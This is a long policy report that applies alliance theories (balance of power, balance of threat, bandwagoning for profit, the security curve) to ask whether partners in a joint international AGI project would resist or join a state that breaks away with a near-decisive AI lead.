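# Whether partners in a joint AGI project would resist or join a member that breaks away with a near-decisive lead

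## What would it mean for a member to break away with a near-decisive lead?

A joint AGI project is a programme in which several states develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) together under shared rules. AGI has no settled definition. This report follows Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) in using the term for AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Supporters hope a joint project would ease the pressure to race, leaving more time to manage the risks, and keep any one government from gaining sole control of the result.

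That hope depends on the members staying in the project. The defector is a member that leaves the project, or breaks its rules, to race ahead alone. The remaining members are the states still in the project afterwards. They might act together against the defector or try to reach a deal with it. Their likely choice matters even before anyone defects, because a government tempted to break away will try to predict it first.

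### Proposals, and what exists today

Two published proposals show what a joint AGI project could look like. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one highly secure facility with a monopoly on advanced AI, while its member states enforce a moratorium on large training runs everywhere else. Forethought prefers a smaller club, "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the international satellite organisation Intelsat. Its nine founding states, with the United States holding 52% of the votes, would contract the work out to AI companies and stop training frontier models (the most capable ones) outside the project.

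No joint AGI project exists. The nearest relative is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), an open, non-profit research lab that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) puts its initial funding at more than €1 billion. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of GPU time a year for five years, roughly what 11,400 AI chips would deliver running continuously. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of operations. EFAI pools money and computing power, but its founders also mean to keep supporting Europe's existing AI companies and want the lab's science to be open, so a member that backed a frontier developer at home would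 hardly count as a defector.

Other arrangements between governments are further removed. Pax Silica, a US-led framework, coordinates the supply chains on which AI depends. It grew from seven signatories in December 2025 to 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, and ten countries signed a further declaration under it in November (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The United States and China have agreed only to talk (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

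There also seems to be no study of what partners in a joint AGI project would do if one of them broke away. Any answer has to rely on general theories of how states respond to a rising power and on analogies with older alliances and weapons projects. Evidence about AI itself helps with narrower questions, such as who controls the supply of chips.

### Decisive and near-decisive leads

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, who examined the idea at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Bostrom's definition of it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Among states, this means a lead large enough for one to dominate all the others.

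A decisive advantage requires much more than being the strongest. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that dominating the world may take far more than the ability to threaten its destruction, since the holder might also have to be safe from any attack, present or future. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was by every measure more powerful than its opponents but still failed to get the political outcome it wanted. By the same reasoning, a state whose AI would let it win a major war with heavy losses has a large lead but not a decisive one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still holds, from a "strategic monopoly", which also overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals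 subject to the holder's will. Only a strategic monopoly would be decisive in Bostrom's sense.

A near-decisive lead is one that the other states expect to become decisive unless someone stops it soon. They still have some chance of stopping it, for example by cutting off supplies or sabotaging data centres, but they expect to lose that chance before long. If they had no chance, the lead would already be decisive and they would have no choice left to make. If they expected to keep their chance, they would merely face a strong competitor, which is normal in world politics.

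Because the definition depends on what the other members expect, they could also treat a lead as near-decisive and later discover that it had stalled. (Whether an AI lead would in fact become decisive is a separate and contested question.) The expectation is enough to create pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the mere pursuit of such a breakthrough could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes", and they cite two precedents from the nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so the precedents show only that a closing window leads people to consider drastic action. Both also involved adversaries, whereas the members of a joint AGI project would be partners.

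### Why late punishment may be no punishment

States break agreements fairly often, and the usual remedies are slow. The injured parties raise tariffs or withhold cooperation, and over the following years the offender loses more than it gained. This works because the offender still needs the others during those years.

A defector with a near-decisive lead may not need them by then. The remaining members have to discover the breach, agree on a response, and wait for the response to hurt. Their punishment can change the outcome only if

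time to detect + time to agree + time to take effect < time until the lead is decisive.

In a hypothetical case, a defector needs 18 months from its first breach to reach a decisive lead. Its former partners take four months to discover the breach and another five to agree on a chip embargo. The embargo takes a further 12 months to slow the work, because the defector keeps using the chips it already has. The work therefore slows only after 21 months, three months too late. The same embargo could ruin a state that needed five years. If the defector can calculate this in advance, the threat of an embargo will not do much to deter it either.

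Both proposals rely partly on slow penalties. Hausenloy and colleagues would have members deny AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to signatories that break the rules. Forethought would bar countries that are not in good standing from all AI-related trade. Measures like these limit how fast a defector can add computing power, but leave it with whatever it has already installed.

Forethought also proposes two faster safeguards aimed explicitly at the United States, which might take full control of the data centres once AGI exists. Half of the project's computing power would sit outside the country, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the founders, two thirds of whom would have to consent to decrypt them.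 With nine founders, six would have to agree, so the United States would need five partners.

The voting rules offer much less protection. Enforcing the agreement counts as a major decision and needs two thirds of the votes, so a member with 52% could block any measure against itself unless the treaty barred it from voting on its own case. The kill switches work only on the project's own data centres, so they would not stop a facility that the defector had secretly built elsewhere. The other members would then have to rely on whatever leverage they have as states.

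### Six members, one defector

In a simple example, six states run a joint AGI project, and one defects and builds a near-decisive lead. The other five each have the same money, chips, researchers and military strength, and none can stop the defector alone. The example leaves open how many it would take, because much depends on that number.

Real members would be far from equal. In the Forethought plan, the eight founders other than the United States share 15% of the equity, an average of less than 2% each. But one of them, the Netherlands, has far more leverage than its share suggests because it is home to the chip-equipment maker ASML. Assuming equal weights sets such differences aside so that the question of willingness can be considered separately.

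Each of the five has four broad responses.

| Response | What the member does | An example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Resist (balancing) | Builds up its own strength, or allies with others, to check the defector | Stops exports of chip-making equipment to the defector |
| Join (bandwagoning) | Aligns with the defector, out of fear or for gain | Asks for access to the defector's models and offers sites for its data centres in return |
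| Leave it to others (buck-passing) | Lets others pay for resistance while hoping that it succeeds | Endorses an embargo in public and exempts its own firms |
| Hedge | Keeps ties with both sides and puts off the choice | Buys the defector's AI services while helping to fund a rival programme |

Forethought lists threats that other countries could make to bring the United States into a joint project, and most of them would work equally well against a state that had left one. They include withholding chips or lithography machines, banning citizens from working on American AI projects, closing markets to American AI, and building a rival programme on the model of Airbus. The most extreme are cyber attacks, strikes on data centres and war. Forethought concedes that many of these look implausible today, but argues that governments would behave differently if they knew AGI was close and feared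 "total disempowerment". That is a reasonable guess, but no government has yet been in that position.

Partners would need a reason to join a defector. Mateusz quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in which a leading coalition of democracies shares the benefits of powerful AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support. A lone defector could make a similar offer. The terms might resemble those Forethought would give well-behaved non-members of its project: cheap but restricted access to models, a share of the equity, and a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Joining is the strongest form of accommodation, which covers any settlement that accepts the defector's lead, from neutrality to alliance.

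Buck-passing and joining the defector both weaken the resistance, but joining weakens it more. A member that sits out removes a fifth of what the five could have mustered, and one that joins the defector also adds that fifth to the other side. Buck-passing is harder to spot, though, because a government can condemn the defector as loudly as anyone while contributing nothing.

European governments already hedge in a somewhat similar way. The EU joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). In November, when Washington wanted to widen the framework into a broader economic security pact, EU countries objected to vague definitions and to the risk to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Three weeks later, seven EU countries launched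 EFAI. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* quotes the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, as saying that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should now invest where dependence was riskiest. So European governments remain inside the American arrangement while funding an alternative to it. They can do this without giving up much because nobody is forcing them to choose. If a defector had a near-decisive lead, the delay itself would hurt them, since the defector would pull further ahead every month they hedged.

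### Two expectations

Fear might unite the five abandoned partners. Each can see that a defector with a decisive advantage could dictate to all of them, whatever it had promised, and that the time to prevent this is running out. This would fit balance-of-threat theory, which holds that states tend to ally against whoever threatens them most. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly expect any grab for a strategic monopoly to "invite a debilitating response", but they are thinking mainly of rival superpowers able to sabotage each other's projects. The five partners may be less able to sabotage the defector's.

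The same fear could also break them up. A member that resisted and failed would be at the mercy of a state it had just tried to cripple. If it joined the defector early, while its chips and political support were still valuable to the defector, it could hope for better terms than the last member to join. Each of the five knows that the other four can reason the same way, which gives it a reason to join before they do.

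## When do states resist a threatening power, and when do they join it?

Scholars of international relations have debated for decades whether states resist a threatening power or join it, and most expect resistance. Foreign policymakers have more often feared that states will join. In 1947 Dean Acheson, later US secretary of state, warned the American cabinet that if Greece fell into the Soviet orbit, the effects would reach Turkey, Italy, France and all of Western Europe. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994) quotes a similar warning from seventeenth-century Spain. If Acheson's reasoning applies to a joint AGI project, the first partner to join the defector would draw others after it, whereas most scholars would expect each of the defector's successes to push the remaining partners closer together.

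### Why survival favours the weaker side

The argument for resistance starts with Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz puts security ahead of wealth and power because no world government protects states from each other, and a state must survive to enjoy anything else it gains. A state choosing between two coalitions should therefore join the weaker one, because the stronger is better able to subjugate it. He grants that states trying to maximise their power would join the stronger coalition, but he thinks states mostly care first about keeping the position they have.

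A newcomer also has more influence on the weaker side, because that side needs it more. Walt (1985), in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, adds that a state allied with the dominant power has to trust in "its continued benevolence". A state does better to curb a potential hegemon, one on its way to dominating the others, while it still can. These arguments seem to give the five remaining members strong reason to side with each other.

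Waltz, however, argued that states are safer on the weaker side only if their coalition is strong enough to deter an attack or defend against one. Walt's *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988) quotes this condition in full, but Schweller ends his quotation just before it and then calls the claim without it curious. The condition makes the claim much less curious, but also limits it to fewer cases. A near-decisive lead leaves the members unsure whether their coalition could still stop the defector. If it could not, Waltz's argument gives them no reason to form a coalition.

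### From power to threat

Taken literally, Waltz's rule that states join the weaker side fails for some of the largest alliances of the twentieth century. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of world industrial production against 19.2% for Germany and Austria-Hungary, so under the rule other states should have joined Germany. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%, yet by the 1980s the American alliance had more than three times the national product of the Soviet one.

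Stephen Walt, who collected these figures, concluded that states ally against the most threatening state, which need not be the strongest. In his balance-of-threat theory, the threat a state poses depends on

- its aggregate power, meaning its total resources;
- its geographic proximity;
- its offensive capability;
- how aggressive others believe its intentions to be.

Of two equally powerful states, the one that seems more aggressive will drive more of the others into an alliance against it.

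Walt first tested the theory at length on the Middle East, in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), whose appendix lists the region's alliances and alignments from 1955 to 1979. He found balancing far more common than bandwagoning. Shared ideology mattered less than threat, and some ideologies divided the states that held them. Foreign aid alone rarely won an ally, and the same was true of political penetration, which is the use of agents, advisers and propaganda inside another country.

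His 1988 article applied the theory to Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, with much the same result. Pakistan shows most clearly how threat differs from power. Its leaders wanted allies chiefly against India, a hostile neighbour but not a superpower, and found them first in the United States and later in China. In 1946 the Soviet Union proposed joint control of the Turkish Straits, which would have allowed Soviet bases there. Turkey's government answered that it would resist by force, even alone, though some American officials doubted this.

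Iran wavered for longer. Early in 1946 Soviet troops were still in the country, and the prime minister, Qavam, tried conciliation. He agreed to an oil deal tied to a complete Soviet withdrawal, and in August he invited three members of the communist Tudeh Party into his cabinet. By late September he had decided that conciliation was not working. He and the Shah had repeatedly asked the American ambassador what help they could count on, but received only cautious advice. In October the Shah ordered the Tudeh ministers out anyway. The United States announced its first arms sale eleven days later.

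According to several accounts, Iran's resistance owed much to the ambassador's private urging, so the Iranians were not acting entirely alone. Still, their government first accommodated a far stronger neighbour and then resisted it. The change took about seven months from Qavam's first talks in Moscow, and the remaining members of an AGI project may not have that long.

A larger difficulty in applying Walt's results here is that all the states he studied lived in a world with two superpowers, so a government that feared one could turn to the other. After its 1962 war with China, India took arms from both the United States and the Soviet Union. The partners of an AI defector might have no comparable patron unless they turned to a rival outside the project.

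### When Walt expects states to give in

Walt accepts that states sometimes bandwagon (join the threatening power) instead of balancing against it. He writes that three circumstances "may increase somewhat" the chance of this: the state is too weak to affect the outcome, it has no credible allies, or a war is under way and its result already looks settled.

Lauer (2017), in *Aliančné správanie štátov v teórii rovnováhy moci*, tested these ideas statistically on Europe after the Napoleonic Wars and South America after independence, both up to the Second World War. For each state in each year, he identified a main threat by adding a score for power (from an index of population, industry, energy use and military strength) to a score for closeness. He counted an alliance with that threat as bandwagoning and an alliance with another state as balancing. Weaker states tended to balance less. Distance,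 the number of available allies and regime type also mattered, though often in different ways on the two continents.

This supports Walt on weakness, with some reservations. Lauer could not measure intentions, and his coding counts a treaty with a third state as resistance to the main threat even if the signatories had another purpose. A state that fails to balance has not necessarily joined anyone, either. The historian Paul Schroeder, whose work Lauer summarises, thinks that states balance less often than they hide, which means ignoring the danger, declaring neutrality or seeking guarantees from several sides. Some of the five might well do the same. Schroeder also thinks that joining the threat is more common than balancing against it, especially among smaller states, which puts him at odds with Walt.

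### Two critics and what is left of their objections

Robert Kaufman argued that democracies balance late and weakly because domestic politics holds them back, and he pointed to the appeasement of Germany in the 1930s. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions remained ambiguous until the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. Schweller finds this convincing, but it does little to rebut Kaufman's claim that democracies balance late. Delay matters more against a near-decisive lead than it did in 1939, since the members might not get a second chance. Regime type made a difference in Lauer's data, but not consistently enough to show how much slower a coalition of democracies would be.

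Deborah Larson objected that states in similar positions often choose opposite sides, and she traced the difference to the standing of their governments at home. A shaky government may join a stronger power to end foreign support for its domestic rivals, to get economic help, or to gain some of the stronger power's prestige. Schweller replies that Walt's theory already predicts that a state with weak institutions and illegitimate leadership will bandwagon, because such a state is weak by Walt's own definition of power.

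That answer defends the theory but makes it harder to disprove, because if weakness can be domestic as well as material, an analyst can nearly always find some after a government has given in. Larson's advice is still sound, though. To guess which partner would yield first, one has to consider each partner's politics as well as its chips and army.

### Joining for gain

Schweller thinks most of Walt's critics lost the argument because they accepted his definitions. Waltz used "bandwagoning" to mean joining the stronger coalition. Walt redefined it as aligning with the source of danger, and later described it as accepting a subordinate role under pressure. Schweller objects that this is capitulation. In ordinary speech, people who climb on a bandwagon are joining the winning side to share in its success.

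The definition also shaped Walt's evidence, since he examined only how states responded to a significant external threat. Schweller borrows a comparison from the political scientist Arnold Wolfers, who likened such states to people in a burning house. Nearly all of them will run for the exits, but that reveals little about how they behave when there is no fire. A harder test would look for states that balanced to protect their long-term security even though nobody directly threatened them. Schweller says Walt therefore has a theory of how states respond to threats, not a general theory of alliances.

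This reflects a disagreement about what states want. Waltz and Walt write as if every state's first aim were to keep what it has. Schweller calls such states satisfied, and contrasts them with revisionist states, which want more than the existing order gives them and will accept risks to get it. Satisfied states balance to avoid losses, while revisionist states join a rising power in the hope of gains, even when it doesn't threaten them.

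Walt had named both motives himself. A state may align with a threatening power to divert an attack elsewhere, or it may join the winning side in a war to share the spoils, as Mussolini did when he declared war on France in 1940. Schweller complains that Walt then dropped the second motive because it did not fit a theory based on threats. Schweller also describes an intermediate case, in which a state caught between roughly equal dangers may join the stronger side simply because it expects that side to win.

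His most useful example for a joint project is Louis XIV's preparation for war against the Dutch in 1672. Louis broke up the Triple Alliance, which had opposed France, by making separate offers. England received £225,000 a year and a promise of territory around the Scheldt estuary. Sweden also changed sides, several German princes took French subsidies, and the Austrian emperor signed a neutrality agreement. Louis needed some of these governments only to stay out of the opposing coalition, not to fight for him.

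Schweller calls smaller states that share in a large aggressor's conquests "jackals", and he notes that they may also fear the aggressor. According to one historian, Stalin took territory alongside Hitler partly to be stronger if Hitler later turned on him. An aggressor may let jackals share the gains even if it doesn't need their help, because this makes them less likely to join its enemies.

These cases show that states do join for profit, and that this can wreck a coalition before the fighting starts. They don't show how often this happens, because Schweller chose them to illustrate his point and didn't count how often states join for profit. Walt's finding that threatened states usually balance is therefore compatible with Schweller's claim that many other states join for gain. The remaining members would certainly be under threat, so Walt's finding covers their situation. But the breakaway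 member might also offer them a great deal, and Walt's test of whether states choose allies for material rewards covered only the kind of aid that the Cold War superpowers could offer.

### The defector as a threat

Scoring the defector on Walt's four components requires judgement because none has an agreed scale. For simplicity, the table assumes six equal states, one of which has left.

| Component | Score | Reason |
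|---|---|---|
| Aggregate power | Moderate, rising | The defector starts with a sixth of the group's resources, but advanced AI could multiply its output |
| Proximity | High | A digital attack reaches a distant country as easily as a neighbour |
| Offensive capability | Probably high | AI that speeds up weapons research and cyber operations favours the attacker if defences lag, but outsiders would have to infer how far it had come |
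| Perceived intentions | High | The defector broke a promise to these same states in order to get ahead of them |

Proximity is the factor that differs most between Walt's cases and this one. During the Second World War, the Shah told American officials that the United States was an especially valuable ally because it had no border with Iran and no selfish aims there. Its distance made it safe to befriend despite its strength. Distance would reassure partners much less about a defector that could disable power grids or steal military secrets from another continent, though the defector would still need ships and aircraft to occupy territory.

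The members might still be less alarmed than the table suggests. Jack Levy and William Thompson, whose statistical work Lauer also reports, found that sea powers with small armies and large economies seldom threatened other states' territory and so seldom provoked the usual balancing. A defector that sold cheap AI services and moved no troops could look more like one of those sea powers than like a land power preparing to invade. Governments used to judging danger by troop movements could be slow to recognize the threat.

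The breach should help the partners recognize the threat. People disputed Hitler's aims for years, which delayed the response to him. Partners who had watched a member sign a treaty and then violate it would have much less to argue about. They would know that it was willing to deceive them for an advantage, especially if it had built its facilities in secret. They would learn less from an open withdrawal under an exit clause.

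However, even a secret breach would not prove that the defector meant to dominate its partners. The defector might claim that another member was about to cheat, or that a rival outside the project was catching up, and some partners might believe it. Walt argues in the second chapter of *The Origins of Alliances* that unalterably aggressive states are the ones that should provoke balancing. A partner that thinks the right concessions would satisfy the defector therefore has a reason to try them first, as Qavam did.

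### How the same lead weakens resistance

As the lead grows, so do the defector's power and offensive capability, which makes it more threatening. But a growing lead also creates the conditions in which Walt expects states to give in. Each member becomes weaker relative to the defector. The other four are still available as allies, but they are less useful if even their combined strength might not be enough. And even if there is no war, the outcome of the race begins to look predictable.

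News that the lead had doubled would therefore both frighten a member and discourage it from resisting. Walt's theory does not specify how to weigh these effects, so we cannot tell from it alone whether discouragement would outweigh fear at some level of power. The theory does suggest that timing matters a great deal. Soon after the breach, the five together would have five times the defector's ordinary resources, and none of Walt's three circumstances would clearly apply. That would be their best time to resist, although they would also have the least proof then that they needed to.

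A more recent hypothesis supports the opposite conclusion. Zhu Yilan (朱奕嵐), in *死生之地、存亡之道*, a paper from Soochow University in Taiwan, distinguishes states that seek gain from those that want to avoid harm, and supposes that both change strategy as danger rises. Gain-seekers join a rising power when the risk is low, wait when it is moderate, and balance against it when it is high. Harm-avoiders hide at first, then submit, and finally resist when the danger becomes extreme. If so, all five members should resist a defector with a near-decisive lead, whatever their motives.

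Zhu presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Its levels also describe only how great the danger is, and don't account for whether resistance could succeed. That may not matter to a state facing annihilation, since it has little left to lose. A member that expected to live comfortably as the defector's dependent would have more reason to consider its chances first.

### Which members might join for gain?

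The five states have equal resources in the simple example, so any difference in how they respond must come from what they want. Schweller would expect the satisfied ones to resist and the dissatisfied ones to consider the defector's offers. States that joined the AGI project had accepted limits on their own programmes, which suggests that most were fairly content with the existing order. But the defector had accepted the same limits, so membership doesn't reliably show that a state is content.

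A member in a serious quarrel with a neighbour would be an obvious candidate to join the defector. Pakistan allied with a distant superpower because of its rivalry with India, and a partner with a similar rivalry might value the defector's help against a local enemy more than it feared the defector. This would harm the coalition most if the neighbour was also one of the five members.

A member that felt cheated by the project might also join the defector. In Forethought's plan, most founders hold very small stakes, and a government that had given up its own frontier programme for such a stake might think it had little to lose by changing sides. The defector could offer it a larger share of the profits than it had ever had.

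By Larson's argument, governments in trouble at home may also join. A cabinet facing recession or unrest could find it hard to refuse cheap access to the world's best AI, especially if the opposition was promising to accept the offer. A more calculating government might join to catch up, taking the defector's technology now to become less dependent on it later. The defector could anticipate this and would probably restrict what it shared.

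Aid had little effect on alignment in the Middle East, so the defector should be cautious about trying to win over its former partners with such offers. The comparison is imperfect, because states that disliked the terms of Soviet or American aid could often ask the other superpower, while a defector well ahead of everyone else would have no rival supplier of equal quality. The defector could also ask for less, as Louis did with the emperor, and reward some members just for staying out of an embargo. It could offer them less than it would for an alliance, and they could defend the deal more easily in public, since neutrality sounds more respectable than changing sides.

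The defector would have an advantage over Louis because some of its rewards, such as medical advances or faster growth, need not be taken from the other partners. Territory has to be taken from someone, who usually fights to keep it. A government could accept the defector's rewards without feeling that it had helped to steal from another state, and its people might gain a great deal even if its position in the world got worse.

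On the other hand, access to a model is easier to take back than a province. According to graduate students' notes on Walt's book, published on Wikisum, allies who balance have their own safety as a reason to keep their word, whereas a dominant state has to make sacrifices before a weaker partner can trust it. A member that joined for gain would therefore want something it could keep, such as chips on its own soil or a full copy of the model weights. The defector would have most reason to withhold those things.

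## Is there a level of power at which resistance gives way to submission?

Walt's theory doesn't specify how large a lead must be before it discourages resistance more than it provokes it. The political scientist Davide Fiammenghi offers an answer, with rough numbers, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011). He argues that as a state's power grows, its security rises, then falls, then rises again. Security here means the state's chance of survival, and power means its total capabilities relative to those of all other states. If he is right, a defector would have to go through a dangerous period on its way to dominance, and its former partners would have a limited time in which resistance made sense.

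### The shape of the curve

A weak state gains from almost any increase in its strength. It becomes a more attractive ally, and its existing allies welcome the help. Its adversaries may notice the growth, but the threat is still too small to justify the effort of forming a coalition.

The gains shrink once the state's alliance is strong enough to deter an attack. More strength then does little for its allies but increases its control over them. At some point they fear that control more than the enemies they joined it to resist, and some leave. Neutral states also start to take sides, because they worry about what would happen to them if one side won outright. Fiammenghi calls the top of this first rise in security the security threshold. Beyond it, each gain in power makes the state less safe, because the others are uniting against it faster than it is growing.

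If the state keeps growing anyway, it may reach what he calls the absolute security threshold. At that point no coalition of the other states could defeat it, so they submit, and its security rises again.

Germany illustrates the first two parts of the curve. In 1887 Bismarck's network of agreements kept it secure. By 1905 it was much stronger but less safe, because France had hardened its attitude, Britain was giving up its isolation, and Russia was turning its alliance with France against Germany.

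In this account, a strong state gradually loses allies as it tightens its control over them. A joint AGI project would break up more abruptly, because the defector itself would leave. The defector would lose its allies as soon as they discovered the breach, perhaps well before its power alone would have driven them away.

Fiammenghi also objects to the usual test of whether states balance, which is to count how many do. Many small states sided with Napoleon, but Denmark or Saxony could do little to make France safer, while Austria, Britain and Russia could endanger it. He therefore looks at the combined effect of other states' choices on the leading state's security. In the example of five equal partners, both methods give the same result. In a real project, three minor members could join the defector without much effect, but if the member that made the chip equipment joined, that might decide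 the outcome.

A state that has passed the first threshold can stop, retreat or go on. Fiammenghi thinks nineteenth-century Britain was wise to remain near the top of the curve, but he considers it equally rational to accept some years of danger in the hope of reaching the second threshold, after which the danger ends. By resisting, the remaining members of an AGI project make the defector's position more dangerous, which gives it another reason to hurry toward the second threshold.

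The defector could also try to make the dip shallower. Fiammenghi lists deception, ideology and subsidies as ways to keep rivals from uniting. He expects subsidies to grow as a would-be hegemon moves past the first threshold and shrink once it passes the second. The partners should therefore expect the most generous offers shortly before they lose the ability to stop the defector.

### Where the two thresholds might lie

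Fiammenghi puts the security threshold at about one third of the military resources in the system. He takes the figure from a 2005 study by Levy and Thompson, who examined how Europe's great powers responded to the leading power between 1495 and 1999. The other great powers tended to balance against a continental state only once it held about a third of the system's military resources. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, a 2007 conference paper by Levy and Thompson, summarises their earlier work as showing systematic balancing against land powers that approached hegemony, but not against leading land powers that fell short of it.

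Fiammenghi calls one third an initial approximation and concedes that it may look arbitrary. He also thinks the threshold should be higher in a world with two great powers, where each already holds a large share. That could matter if the defector's main competitor were a superpower outside the project.

The absolute threshold seems easier to locate. A state with more than half of all capabilities outweighs everyone else combined, so 50% is the natural limit. But a coalition never gets full use of its members' strength, because they have to agree on aims and share the burden, they duplicate one another's work, and some hold back. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, pointed out that a leading state would need more than half only if balancing imposed no burden on the other states, and alliances always impose one. Fiammenghi therefore lowers the threshold to about 45%, the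 share Thompson had used to describe a nearly unipolar system.

A short calculation shows how much waste this assumes. If a coalition loses a fraction *w* of its members' combined strength, it only just matches a leader whose share of the total is

(1 − *w*) / (2 − *w*).

| Share of its strength that the coalition wastes | Leader's share at which the two sides are equal |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
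| 18% | 45% |
| One third | 40% |
| Half | 33% |

A threshold of 45% thus corresponds to a coalition that wastes a little under a fifth of its strength. Neither Thompson nor Wohlforth measured this waste to get the figure, so it is little more than a sensible guess. In the last row, where the coalition wastes half its strength, the two thresholds are equal. Such a coalition would have lost its chance of winning by the time the leader looked dangerous enough to unite it, so resistance would never be both likely and useful.

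Five partners that had already run a project together might waste less than most coalitions, since their officials would know each other and have procedures for making joint decisions. But some of those procedures, and perhaps much of the equipment, would have depended on the member that left.

### Would an AI leader look like a land power or a sea power?

The one-third figure describes states with large armies. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, compared the European system with the global maritime system over five centuries and found that coalitions against the leader were frequent in Europe but much less so at sea. These coalitions were fewer and smaller when power at sea was more concentrated. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups.

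American Power Blog's *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010) reproduces much of their explanation. States care most about their territory and constitutional order, and the greatest danger to both is a large army that can cross the border, seize land and replace the government. Sea powers build navies to protect trade and are usually also the leading economic powers, so other states can profit from siding with them. People may resent unfair terms of trade, but they fear conquest far more. Norman Angell wrote in 1915 that the world feared German militarism but not British "marinism" because only militarism encroached on social and political freedom.

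Fiammenghi does not use the naval data because he doubts that all the leaders in it were dominant. It includes Portugal and the Netherlands as leading powers, although neither came close to hegemony, so he is not surprised that other states didn't unite against them. This objection is serious because, without those two, the finding would rest heavily on Britain and the United States, a small number of leaders from which to predict how states would treat an AI power.

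If a defector that made its money by selling AI services resembled a sea power in every respect, it would gain allies as it grew, without first losing support. There would be little resistance, so the question of when resistance gives way to submission would hardly arise.

The comparison with sea powers probably fails near the end of the leader's rise. A state with a decisive lead could threaten the others' constitutional order even without a large army. It might disable their defences, or make their economies so dependent on its systems that no government could refuse its demands. An AI leader could therefore look like a sea power for most of its rise and pose the threat of a land power only near the end. Its partners would then resist later than the one-third figure suggests, with less time left before the second threshold.

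Two details of the theory point towards earlier resistance. Levy and Thompson, as quoted by Fiammenghi, think that land powers alarm others by what they are, while global powers do so by what they do. The defector would already have done something alarming by breaking its agreement. Levy and Thompson also argue that sea powers threaten each other more than they threaten land powers. By analogy, a member with its own frontier AI industry would see the defector as a direct competitor and might turn against it early, while a member that mainly bought AI from others would feel less threatened.

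### Why so few states resisted the United States after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left the world unipolar, with the United States far stronger than any other state. Many scholars expected the other major powers to ally against it, but for the most part they did not. The reason matters here because their behaviour is the most recent evidence of how states treat a leader they may be unable to stop.

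Fiammenghi thinks other states formed no coalition against the United States because it had already passed the absolute threshold, so even governments that disliked its primacy could do little about it. Wohlforth had argued in 1999 that unipolarity was durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was American withdrawal from world affairs. Levy and Thompson see no puzzle in the lack of a coalition, because the United States is a sea power and sea powers have seldom provoked coalitions.

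Both explanations fit the lack of a hostile alliance, but they imply different responses to a defector. If states gave in because the United States was too strong, we should expect the partners to resist as long as they think they can win. If states stayed calm because the United States did not threaten their territory, the partners might accept a defector's lead even while they could still reverse it, provided the defector behaved mildly.

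Other scholars, including Robert Pape and T. V. Paul, thought that resistance had begun in a quieter form. They called it soft balancing, meaning diplomatic, economic and institutional obstruction that stops short of a military alliance. Supporters of the idea pointed to French, German and Russian opposition to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Paul thought that states could turn soft balancing into open balancing if the leading power became threatening.

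Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, tested this claim. They argued that an action counts as soft balancing only if a state would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful. Otherwise the term simply gives ordinary disagreements a grander name. They then looked for other motives: economic interest, regional security, disputes over particular policies, and domestic politics. They applied this test to the four cases that supporters cited most:

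- Russia's help for Iran's nuclear programme;
- Russia's partnerships with China and India;
- military cooperation within the European Union;
- opposition to the Iraq war.

They found no evidence in any of them that American power, or the threat that might come with it, had influenced what the other states did.

Their test is strict, and motives are hard to separate, since a government that sells reactors for profit may also be pleased to annoy Washington. But they are right that obstruction alone is weak evidence of balancing. In the decade after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, France left NATO's military command and bought gold from the US Treasury to undermine the international monetary system, and America's main European allies refused to help in Vietnam. None of these countries was becoming a geopolitical rival. If the partners of an AI defector condemned it and held up its exports,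 the defector could find it hard to tell whether they were starting to balance against it or bargaining for a better deal.

In their 2008 book *World Out of Balance*, Brooks and Wohlforth went further, arguing that once power is concentrated enough, the usual constraints on the leading state largely stop working. A 2015 book review on Oliver Stuenkel's website called this premature. It counted as balancing Russia's annexation of Crimea, the refusal of Brazil, India, China and South Africa to help isolate Russia afterwards, and probably China's island-building in the South China Sea. It did not count the new international institutions that China had helped set up without the United States, because these let China choose between rival frameworks instead of opposing the American one.

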